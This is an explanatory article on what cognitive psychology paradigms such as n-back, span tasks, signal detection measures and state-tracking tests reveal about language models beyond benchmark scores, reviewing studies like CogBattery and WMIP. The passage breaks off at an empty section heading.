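# What Cognitive Psychology Tests Reveal About Language Models Beyond Capability Benchmarks

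## How a cognitive test differs from a capability benchmark

Cognitive psychology is the experimental study of mental processes such as memory, attention and reasoning. Its standard tasks are small and rather artificial. For example, a participant repeats digits backwards, or presses a key whenever a letter matches the one from two steps earlier. Since about 2022, researchers have turned many of these tasks into text and run them on large language models. They hope to learn how a model goes wrong, which is hard to see from capability benchmarks, the usual method of evaluation. A capability benchmark is a set of problems used to rank models by the share they solve.

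### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the network as computing the probability of every possible next word, given the words before it. Developers then train it further by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in detail. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and runs the network again.

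The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter supplies. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, including both the prompt and the reply. The network itself retains nothing between calls, so an experimenter running a fifty-trial task has to paste the earlier trials into each new prompt.

Many recent models reason in written steps, also called chain of thought, before they answer. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools and sees the results of its earlier actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight, for instance when it creates files or delegates work to other agents.

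### What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark score is the fraction of problems a model answers correctly. It doesn't show which problems the model failed or what it answered instead. Two models that both score 80% may have failed entirely different problems. On an arithmetic word problem, a model may misread the question, lose an intermediate figure, use an irrelevant number, or reach the right result but print it in a format the scoring program rejects. All four count equally as wrong answers.

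Averaging over many varied problems makes a score stable, so it is reasonable for ranking models, but it is a poor basis for diagnosing their failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged" because the same systems do well on difficult benchmarks and fail some basic tasks. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment often seem to overstate practical usefulness because benchmarks do not capture the full complexity of real work. Researchers who borrow from psychology object that, even within the test, the score does not separate one cause of failure from another.

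### Condition contrasts, controls and errors

A paradigm is a standard experimental task with controlled conditions. In the n-back paradigm, a participant sees letters one at a time and reports whether the current letter matches the one n positions earlier. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a text version in *CogBattery* that ignores case, so when n is 2 and the sequence is G, V, g, the correct answer at the third letter is "match".

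Suppose an experimenter suspects that a model registers that a letter is familiar and loses track of where it stood. The experimenter then adds lures, letters that did occur recently but at the wrong distance. The control condition consists of ordinary non-targets, letters with no recent match at all. The condition contrast is the difference between the two rates of wrong "match" answers:

contrast = error rate on lures − error rate on ordinary non-targets

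Factors that affect both lure trials and ordinary non-target trials, such as reading the instructions, handling the format and a general readiness to say "match", largely cancel out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. A model that errs on 30% of lures and 30% of ordinary non-targets says "match" too often in general, whereas a model that errs on 30% of lures and 5% of ordinary non-targets has particular trouble with familiar letters. The lure trials alone would not distinguish the two models.

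The difference between two conditions, or contrast, is informative only if the control is well matched. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, so a fair control needs filler of the same length. Contrasts also shrink towards zero when a model gets nearly everything right, or nearly everything wrong, in both conditions. They often have low reliability too, which is partly why Hou and colleagues used overall performance scores instead when they correlated tasks with one another.

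The other source of information is the error pattern, meaning which wrong answers a model gives and when. One item from the Cognitive Reflection Test asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, but "100" comes quickly to mind, so answering "100" is a recognizable intuitive error in a way that answering "37" is not. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the test's three items to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and it gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three.

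### The same accuracy from opposite failures

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard method for analyzing match/no-match tasks. An invented example shows why accuracy is not enough. Two models each see 100 targets, where "match" is correct, and 100 non-targets. A "match" answer counts as a hit on a target and a false alarm on a non-target.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 targets | 90 | 60 |
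| False alarms, out of 100 non-targets | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Response criterion, c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Signal detection theory, as described in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), assumes that every trial produces some amount of evidence for a match, such as a feeling of familiarity. The amount varies from trial to trial, following one bell curve for targets and another, with a lower average, for non-targets. The respondent says "match" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The hit rate H is the area under the target curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the area under the non-target curve above it.

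Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, and the two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For model A, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.40) about −0.25, so d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c is about −0.51. For model B, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) about −1.28, so d′ is again 1.53 but c is about +0.51. A negative c means the respondent leans towards "match", a positive c means it leans towards "no match", and zero means no lean.

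The two models are equally good at telling targets from non-targets, but they make different errors. Each makes 50, of which 40 are false alarms for model A and 40 are misses for model B. If only one trial in ten is a target, model A's accuracy falls to 63% and model B's rises to 87%, even though their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. A third model with 75% hits and 25% false alarms would also score 75% in the balanced test, but its d′ is lower, at 1.35. Models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in bias or sensitivity.

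A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for the other. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies for that would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. Something similar happens with real language models. In *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), two versions of one model earned the same score in a balloon-inflating game despite having opposite attitudes to risk.

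d′ is free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which can't be checked with a plain yes/no task. Perfect scores are a more practical problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction, which Hou and colleagues also apply, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of trials. With that correction, a flawless model gets a d′ of about 3.96 with 20 trials of each kind and about 5.62 with 200, so the maximum d′ depends on the number of trials. d′ also only summarizes the hit and false-alarm rates, and calculating it doesn't establish that anything inside a language model corresponds to the two bell curves.

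### What changes when a human task becomes text

The largest change is that the earlier part of the test stays visible. A person doing the n-back task has to hold the last few letters in mind, whereas a model can read them in its prompt, along with its own earlier answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) splits working memory into maintenance (holding information against interference) and manipulation (selecting it, updating it and acting on it). When the history is visible, a model can read the information instead of maintaining it, but still has to manipulate it. People also scored higher when they could see their history. In a search game where players open boxes to find tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out, eleven participants averaged 0.900 without a record of their moves and 0.981 with one,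 where 1 is perfect.

List learning shows how far the meaning of a test can shift. In the California Verbal Learning Test, people try to recall a list of 16 words over several rounds. The human sample that Hou and colleagues used recalled 7.20 words on the first round and gained about 1.5 words with each further round. Their 54 language models recalled 13.50 words at once and then got slightly worse. The written list was still in the prompt, and the "delays" between stages were only labels, so Hou and colleagues decline to treat the model curve as an estimate of learning or retention. I

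Text versions of these tests also remove time pressure. In a go/no-go task, people must press a key quickly for one color and hold back for another, and much of the difficulty lies in stopping a movement already under way. The text version asks for the word PRESS or WITHHOLD and sets no deadline. Experimenters also lose reaction times, a serious loss for the Stroop task, in which participants name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. People get over 90% of these conflicting trials right, and psychologists usually measure the conflict by how much it slows them down. With models, they can measure only errors, and the task uses a color label instead of colored ink.

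Hou and colleagues took one reply per step, at a setting that makes the output as predictable as possible, so they could not estimate how much a model's answers vary. They did not test people on the text versions, so any gap between humans and models reflects differences in the tasks as well as in the respondents. They also did not check whether the published test materials had been in the models' training data.

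### From GPT-3 to batteries

The worry about training data dates from the start of this research. Binz and Schulz released their GPT-3 study in 2022, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2023. They first gave GPT-3 twelve vignettes, short written scenarios from famous experiments. It answered six correctly and made typical human mistakes on the other six. Small changes to the vignettes disrupted much of this pattern. In Wason's card task, where the participant picks which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, GPT-3 chose correctly when the cards were in the order A, K, 4, 7 but incorrectly when they were in the order 4, 7, A, K. After reading that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, it put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20%. Binz and Schulz concluded that the vignettes could not show whether GPT-3 was reasoning or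 repeating text it had seen.

They therefore moved to tasks that a program generates trial by trial. The horizon task is the most instructive of these, because a model scored well on it without showing the process it tests for. A player chooses repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. The experimenter dictates the first four choices to control what the player knows. In one condition, the player sees one option three times and the other only once. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar option is worthwhile with six choices left, because the player can use what it reveals in later choices, but not with only one. The test compares the first free choice in the two cases, where the player has the same information and only the number of remaining choices differs.

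People pick the less familiar option more often when six choices remain, but GPT-3 showed no such shift. It still did better than people overall. Its average regret, the gap between the expected payoff of the best option and that of the chosen one, was 2.72, against 3.24 for humans. A benchmark that recorded only payoffs would have ranked GPT-3 above the human participants without revealing that it ignored the number of choices remaining. GPT-3 also tended to pick whichever option it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to next-word training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. The history shown to GPT-3 may therefore have caused this error.

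GPT-3 is obsolete, and its particular failures are a poor guide to current models. But later researchers kept the method used to test it and extended it into cognitive batteries, which are sets of paradigms given to every model in a study. CogBattery covers 13 paradigms and 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Haznitrama and colleagues ran three clinical tests on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also confirmed that a single general factor accounts for much of the difference between models on ordinary benchmarks.

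### Three claims that need separate evidence

Reports of such results often make three claims without distinguishing them. The most modest is that a test locates a failure, meaning that performance drops when one feature of the task changes and that a suitable control rules out the obvious alternative explanations. An experimenter can establish this with the test alone, by repeating it with new items and wording.

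Calling the failure a working-memory limit or weak inhibition is a stronger claim. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026), a preprint without peer review, cites the psychometrician Samuel Messick's principle that validity belongs to the inferences people draw from scores. In the paper's own experiment, an AI judge rated how well models executed tools, and the items on the rating scale agreed with one another acceptably. But ratings fell sharply in the condition where the experimenters had withheld all tools, so models were getting low scores for obeying the setup. To justify a cognitive name for a failure, a researcher has to show that the model understood the task and that other tests of the supposed ability give similar results. Hou and colleagues recommend keeping behavioral measurements separate from cognitive interpretations.

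The most practically important claim is that the result predicts behavior elsewhere, such as whether an agent will lose track of its instructions halfway through a long job. Evidence for this claim has to come from outside the test, and the prediction should improve on what an ordinary benchmark score already offers. The claim does not depend on the cognitive name given to the result. If model A's tendency to answer "match" went along with a tendency to approve faulty work, an engineer could use that information without deciding what to call the tendency.

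## N-back and span tests: a memory limit or a misunderstood task

People can hold only a few items in working memory at once, and psychologists measure this limit with n-back and span tasks. Many language models also do worse on these tasks as the load rises. The reason is not obvious, since the letters and digits stay in the prompt throughout. Some researchers have interpreted the decline as a memory limit, while others suspect that many models were never doing the task the experimenter intended.

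### How the tasks work

The table below is a worked example of a short 2-back sequence. The last column shows the answers of someone following the 1-back rule, which compares each letter with the one just before it.

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer | Answer under the 1-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | no match | no match |
| 2 | T | none | no match | no match |
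| 3 | K | K | match | no match |
| 4 | R | T | no match | no match |
| 5 | R | K | no match | match |
| 6 | K | R | no match | no match |

The R at position 4 is an ordinary non-target. The R at position 5 is a lure because another R came one step earlier, and the K at position 6 is a lure because another K came three steps earlier. Someone following the 1-back rule still gets four of the six 2-back answers right, so a mediocre score can come from following the wrong rule.

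In a forward digit span task, people repeat a list of digits in the order they received it. In a backward span task, they repeat it in reverse. Typical adults manage about seven digits forward and five backward. In an operation span task, people memorize a series of letters, judging whether simple equations are correct between one letter and the next, and then recall the letters in order. The arithmetic makes it hard to keep rehearsing the letters.

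### The claim that ChatGPT has a human-like limit

The dispute goes back to *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to represent ChatGPT. The model received 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, with 8 matches and 16 non-matches per sequence. The letters arrived one at a time in a conversation, and the model replied "m" for a match and a dash otherwise.

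Sensitivity (d′) fell steeply as n rose, to about 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues had set the capacity limit at a d′ of 1, so they put the model's capacity at about 3. Human performance also drops markedly at 3-back. Gong and colleagues called the resemblance striking and suggested that a fundamental constraint in the model's architecture might explain it. GPT-4 stayed well above the threshold at all three loads, but it was too expensive to test further, so its capacity remained unknown.

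The figure of 3 depends heavily on the threshold and the version of the task. When the experimenters told the model after each letter whether its last answer was right, d′ was not reliably above 1 even at 2-back. Asking the model to write out its reasoning changed the results little, but the prompt asked for the reasoning after the answer, so it could not inform that answer.

Six smaller open models scored poorly throughout, and their scores did not change reliably between 1-back and 3-back. A memory limit should produce good scores at a light load and worse scores at a heavy one, so low scores even at 1-back suggest another cause.

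### Errors that fit a different task

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, reused the same letter sequences but required the model to name the letter it was comparing with the current one, as in "k and t are different". A wrong letter shows how far back the model looked, which "no match" alone does not. Each test also began with a solved example of 24 letters.

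All eight models named the right letter every time at 1-back. At higher loads they fell into three tiers:

| Tier | Models | Correct letter, 2-back | Correct letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57%, 51% | 36%, 43% |
| High | Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 81%, 99% | 84%, 93% |

Hu and Lewis then checked whether the errors fitted an m-back task, with m different from the n in the instructions. They gave one model from each tier the 2-back instructions, along with completed sets of answers that followed the 1-back, 2-back or 3-back rule. For each set, they measured the probability the model assigned to the letters in those answers.

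Qwen 1.5 14B, a low-tier model, assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after the solved example. The replies it generated also named the immediately preceding letter almost every time. It also failed a practice session with short sequences and corrections, in which it had ten attempts to get two consecutive answers right. An experimenter who saw a person do this would conclude that the person had misunderstood the instructions. The model was consistently carrying out the wrong task, which a shortage of memory does not explain.

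Gemma 2 27B, from the middle tier, failed differently. With the solved example, it favored the 2-back rule and followed it at the start of each sequence. About halfway through the 24 letters, 1-back answers became more common than 2-back answers. To find out whether the model's own errors were driving this drift, Hu and Lewis planted answers in the conversation history. The more 1-back answers they planted, the more 1-back answers the model gave afterward. Planted correct answers had a much weaker effect. Hu and Lewis extend this account to GPT-3.5, although their detailed analysis is of Gemma. When a model starts with the correct task and drifts to a different one, its average score over the whole sequence is middling, which looks like limited capacity.

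Llama 3.1 70B did well enough to be tested on harder versions of the task, up to 10-back. At every load from 1-back to 9-back, it assigned the highest probability to answers that followed the instructed rule, which is good evidence that it had understood the instructions. Its match/no-match answers were correct 83% of the time at 8-back, 78% at 9-back and 72% at 10-back. When it was first shown solved examples of every easier level, starting from 1-back, these figures rose to 90%, 90% and 85%.

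The scores at the highest loads are less impressive than they look, because 16 of the 24 letters are non-matches and a model that always answered "different" would score 67%. A better measure is how often Llama named the correct letter, which was 57% at 10-back without the easier examples. That figure probably includes the first ten letters of each sequence, where the correct reply is "none", because the published percentages fit a count over all 1,200 letters. If Llama got all of those first ten right, it named the correct letter on only about 26% of the others.

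So the capacity claim is doubtful for the low and middle tiers, because comparing scores at 1-back, 2-back and 3-back measures the effect of load only if the model follows the right rule at each level. The claim could still hold for Llama, whose performance also fell as n rose even though it continued to favor the right rule. Hu and Lewis say only that misunderstanding and drift explain the poor scores "at least in part".

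The answer format also affects performance. Even the low-tier models improved greatly when asked to recite all the recent letters before each answer. People would have no time to do this. A capacity that changes this much with the answer format is hard to regard as a fixed property of the model.

### CogBattery's comparison with people

Hou and colleagues use their CogBattery to test a much wider sample of 54 models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The battery's 13 paradigms cover working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own answers). For each paradigm, they compare the models with human data from its source study, mostly records of individual participants. They also repeat the comparison with only the models that reach a minimum level of performance on the task.

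On 2-back, both people and models answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-targets, so the models showed a human-like lure effect. But the models also answered "match" to 32.8% of ordinary non-targets, compared with 7.1% for people. This gap appeared in 39 of the 54 models, and it remained when Hou and colleagues removed 16 models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Among the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, the gap was 35 percentage points, though with a 95% interval from about 10 to 64.

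A memory limit does not explain well why the models gave false alarms to letters with no recent match. These errors could come from a general bias towards answering "match" or from a failure to follow the rule. The models also barely distinguished targets from lures, answering "match" only 4.8 points more often for targets, compared with 36.7 points for people.

The gate does not settle which explanation is right. To pass, a model only has to answer "match" more often for targets than for non-targets, by more than chance would explain. Of the 32 models that passed, 19 had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on targets and on non-targets) below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Hou and colleagues state that their gates do not establish comprehension. In the Stroop task, for example, a model can pass by reading the word instead of the color label.

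The digit-span results separate storage from use more clearly:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits forward | 75.0% | 32.7% |
| Three digits backward | 61.1% | 96.1% |

Forward span is mostly a copying task when the digits are in the prompt. A model that can reproduce nine digits has enough memory for three, so its errors on short backward lists must come from reversing the digits or from following the instruction to do so. Counting how many of the wrong backward answers list the digits in forward order would be one way to tell which.

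How poorly models do on backward span also depends on the model and the prompt. A smaller study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), found forward spans of over 50 digits and backward spans of 11 to 20 for most models. Its smallest model had 7 billion parameters, and its prompts included two examples.

On operation span, CogBattery's models placed 58% of letters correctly, compared with 76% for people. The 33 models that could handle three-letter lists did not differ reliably from people. Much of the overall deficit therefore comes from models that could not handle even these short lists.

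### Task demands and checks of comprehension

Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem with children. A child may fail a test because the question was confusing, or because answering it also required remembering several things. Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand is a feature that makes a test harder for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, turning sums into a story adds an auxiliary demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

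Hu and Frank compared pairs of tests that aim at the same ability with different demands. For example, one reasoning problem says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the high-demand version, the model has to write the price of the coat, $1.50. In the low-demand version, the experimenter only checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to $1.50 than to the intuitive wrong answer. The demand gap is:

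demand gap = accuracy on the low-demand version − accuracy on the high-demand version

They also tested grammar in two ways, by asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical and by measuring which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Across analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar, models did worse on the high-demand versions, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Comparing small and large models on a high-demand task can therefore exaggerate the difference in their underlying ability. A small model's low n-back score is thus particularly weak evidence of a small memory.

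A low-demand test can still be unfair. Forced-choice results depend on which wrong answers the researcher picks, and easy ones can inflate a model's score. The boundary between a task's demands and the ability it tests is also debatable. Continuing to follow the 2-back rule for 24 letters could count as a separate demand or as part of working memory, and Hu and Frank acknowledge that psychology has no precise definition of a task demand.

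Even so, these studies suggest some practical checks:

| Check | If the model misread the task | If the load is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answers against nearby rules, such as 1-back | Another rule fits better | The n-back rule fits best |
| Add solved examples | Scores rise sharply | Scores rise little |
| Replace the model's earlier answers with correct ones | Drift to another rule weakens or stops | Scores still fall as n rises |
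| Compare answer probabilities instead of written replies | Scores may recover | Scores stay low |
| Reword the instructions | Scores vary widely | Scores stay fairly steady |

The first check is the most informative because it identifies which task the model was doing. Solved examples are more ambiguous, since they raised Llama's 10-back score even though it already seemed to understand the task. A perfect 1-back score is nearly useless as a comprehension check, because a model that always looks one letter back will pass.

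Rewording prompts matters most when researchers rank models. De Langis and colleagues used 30 variants of each prompt across five tasks. When Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at least ten percentage points under one variant, another variant had a 16% chance of reversing their order by at least as much.

### A limit that survives the checks

A newer study, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026), applies several of these controls and still finds a decline. Gong, who was also first author of the ChatGPT study, tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved sequences. The history always showed the correct earlier answers, so a model could not drift by copying its own mistakes. Gong also checked which k-back rule best fitted each model's answers at six loads. The best-fitting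 rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them small models at 4-back or above.

Median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to 79% of lures one step away from the target position, but to only 4% of other non-targets, far below the 32.8% in CogBattery. One likely reason for the difference is that Gong used practice sequences to set a separate decision threshold for each model, which removes much of any general tendency to answer "match". CogBattery scored the models' replies without adjusting for this tendency.

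Gong then looked inside the models to see where the process failed. A language model looks back at earlier text using components called attention heads, which give each earlier position a weight and combine what those positions contain. Even when a model missed a match, the main heads for the task were usually attending to the right letter. They were off target on only 16% of missed matches at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back.

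When the model mistook a lure for a match, its attention usually went to the lure, as expected from heads that search for a repeated letter. But the model still had the information it needed to reject the lure. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly at 2-back, whereas the model's own preference for "match" separated them only slightly better than chance.

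These results show that the information was present, but not why the model failed to use it. To find the cause, Gong intervened directly in the models' processing. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised d′ by a median of just 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the target raised it by 0.60, and it helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and load. In Qwen2.5 14B, 3-back d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's unaided 2-back score of 2.42. Erasing an equally large random part of the internal activity had almost no effect. The procedure identifies the cause, but it isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing which letter is the target.

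The limit in these models is therefore real, and it arises because the other letters interfere when the model turns the information it has retrieved into an answer. It has little to do with how many letters the model can store. Some theories of human working memory also explain errors by interference between items, so the comparison with people has some merit.

The architecture alone does not impose the limit, although the original ChatGPT study had suggested it might. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) reports that a two-layer network trained on working-memory tasks can learn to do them perfectly. Gong's own two-layer networks, with a suitable position encoding, showed no decline in performance up to 6-back.

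All 15 of Gong's models answered immediately, without written steps, and evidence on models that reason first is limited. CogBattery included three such models, Qwen3 4B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They were the only models to reach a balanced accuracy of 80% on 2-back, and the only ones to separate targets from lures better than people did. A model that reasons in writing can list the recent letters before it answers, much as in Hu and Lewis's recitation format, so it may avoid the interference that Gong found. Results from three small models aren't enough to establish this, and CogBattery tested no closed models, which include many of the strongest current systems.

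## Tracking a state that keeps changing

An n-back answer depends on comparing letters that are already in the prompt. Many practical questions instead require state tracking, which means working out the current value of something after a series of changes, when the text doesn't state that value anywhere. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the examples of following a chess game from its moves, evaluating computer code and keeping track of people and objects in a long story. Similarly, an agent that has moved some files and deleted others has to work out which ones are left.

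### A running total of points

The test in *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind CogBattery, uses very simple arithmetic. One item gives three people a starting score, lists three updates and asks how many points Leo has at the end:

| Update | Leo | James | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Carol gives 2 points to Leo | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Leo loses 2 points | 15 | 18 | 13 |
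| Leo loses 3 points | 12 | 18 | 13 |

The answer is 12. Nobody needs the whole table to find it, because the other two scores are irrelevant to the question:

final score = starting score + sum of that person's gains and losses = 15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12

The main set has 60 such items, 20 each with three, five and seven updates. A program generates them and discards any item in which the person's score ends where it began, so a model can't succeed by copying the starting value. The prompt asks for only the final number, and the software cuts the reply off after 16 tokens, which leaves little room for written steps. A reply earns credit only if it contains exactly one integer, and it is correct. The prompt also falsely states that the model cannot refer back to the starting scores, although the full list stays in its context.

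The 18 models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2, and none ran in a reasoning mode. They answered 84.9% of the separate single-update items correctly and 31.7% of the main set, and every model did worse on the main set. GPT-5.2 got 56 of the 60 items right and GPT-4.1 got 49, while several small models got almost none.

Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with 100. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 2 of 20 items right. Formatting does not explain the failures at 100 updates, because 329 of the 360 replies contained exactly one integer, and 326 of those integers were wrong. However, Hou and colleagues wrote new items for each length, so differences between the items may have contributed to the decline.

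### Earlier scores and untouched scores

A model might have some shortcut to the final score that works without following the changes. To check this, Hou and colleagues asked for a person's score partway through a list. Models were right 53.3% of the time about the score after that person's first update, 36.4% after the second and 30.0% after the third, so the final score was no easier to reach than the earlier ones. Some wrong answers were scores the person had at a different point in the list. When asked for the second score, models gave the first in 47 replies and the last in 19.

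Another possibility is that models have trouble finding the right person in a crowded list. The control for this, called readout, keeps the same names, starting scores and sizes of update but assigns the updates to other people. The correct answer is then simply the starting score. The condition contrast is:

contrast = accuracy when the scores change − accuracy when they stay the same

Updating a score is harder than finding one. When the question concerned one person, accuracy was 28.6% with changes and 37.8% without them, a drop of about 9 points. When it concerned four people, accuracy was 23.3% with changes and 51.7% without them, a drop of about 28 points.

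But accuracy was poor even on unchanged scores. Many of these errors, though not all, were replies that hit the token limit. In the one-person version, nine of the smaller models together gave 95 answers in the correct format, and 86 were wrong even though no update applied to the person in question. These models may have been applying other people's updates. The effect of updating is clearer in Llama 3.3 70B, which got 53 of 60 right on unchanged scores and 4 of 60 on changed ones. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both conditions.

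### What happens when models have room to write

The most serious objection to treating these scores as a measure of tracking ability also comes from Hou and colleagues. They gave the same 60 items to the same models with a higher token limit, and then with a request for written steps. In the table, a reply in either condition counts as correct if its last integer is right, whatever comes before it.

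| Instruction | Token limit | Integer scored | Correct, out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final number | 16 | The only one | 342 (31.7%) |
| Give only the final number | 16 | The last one | 355 (32.9%) |
| Give only the final number | 512 | The last one | 550 (50.9%) |
| Think step by step, then answer | 512 | The last one | 950 (88.0%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 of 60 in the original test, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14. The 16-token limit cut off all of Sonnet's replies and 45 of Opus's. With a 512-token limit and the same instruction, both models scored 60 of 60. Most of their longer replies contained several numbers, which suggests that they wrote out the updates despite being asked for only the answer.

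Four models (the two Claudes, Falcon3 3B and Qwen3 4B) account for 191 of the 195 correct answers that the higher limit added. The other 14 models barely gained from it. Without the four, accuracy on the original test is only 38.7%, compared with 86.7% on single updates. Truncation therefore explains the scores of a few models but not most of the gap between one update and several.

Asking for written steps had a much broader effect than raising the limit. All 18 models scored higher, and 12 got every item right. The 14 models that had gained little from the higher limit reached 84.6%. Most models can evidently work through three to seven updates, but not reliably when they answer immediately.

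So the score on the original test reflects both how accurately a model gives the result of several updates without written working and how well it follows the required format. As with the n-back tests, wording alone can change the score greatly, so it does not measure a fixed capacity. With new instructions that stressed giving only a number, Opus 4.5 scored 52 of 60 within 16 tokens, which shows that it could do most of the items without working. On a separate set of 30 items, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 with the original wording and 27 with a casual one.

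The original condition still matters to developers whose software needs the model to answer with only a number. Scores in that condition also correlate with scores on a public benchmark of tool use, but so do scores on single-step arithmetic. Hou and colleagues did not repeat the lists of 10 to 100 updates with written steps, so their results don't show how many updates a model can track accurately when it writes out its steps.

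### Why one pass limits sequential work

Written steps help partly because of the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and passes its results up to the next. Results from a high layer cannot return to a lower one until the model has produced a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. The number of operations that can build on one another in a single pass therefore depends mainly on the number of layers and very little on the length of the text.

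Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put figures on this for Google's Gemma 3 models. They calculated an upper bound on the longest chain of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can carry out without writing anything down. For the version with 27 billion parameters and a text of T tokens, the bound is:

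maximum depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

For the longest text the model accepts, the bound is 11,662 operations. Doubling the text's length adds only 20 operations to the bound, whereas making twice as many updates one after another would take twice as many operations.

This is a problem only if a task requires its updates to happen one after another. Merrill and colleagues use a light switch as an easy case. Counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd or even is enough to tell whether the light is on. The order doesn't matter, so a network can process all the flips together. The same is true of adding up points.

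Swaps are harder because each one acts on the arrangement left by earlier swaps. Suppose three balls are in the order A, B, C. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives B, C, A. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B. With only three objects, the whole sequence can still be reduced to two running counts, which a network of fixed depth can compute. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes this shortcut.

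Nobody knows a shortcut of this kind for five or more objects. Merrill and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for sequences of every length if a widely held conjecture is true. The conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is that circuits of constant depth cannot do everything that circuits can do when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. They prove the same limit for several state-space models, a newer design that developers had hoped would track states better.

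The theorem is about sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't predict failure at seven swaps or even 100. A network can combine neighboring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, as long as it keeps them in order. Combining 100 swaps this way takes seven rounds, and large models have dozens of layers.

Written steps remove the limit because each intermediate result goes back into the first layer of the network, so the next pass can start from it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, especially in networks with few layers. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar,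 2025) reports that written steps also helped ordinary language models on tasks with up to ten swaps.

The WMIP results do not demonstrate this limit, because Leo's final score is a sum and the order of the updates does not affect it. A transformer can in principle add such a list in a single pass, and GPT-5.2 answered 56 of the 60 items correctly without visible steps. The theory explains why models would need to write out steps for long chains of swaps, but the decline on sums more likely reflects the methods that models happen to have learned.

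### How models compute a state

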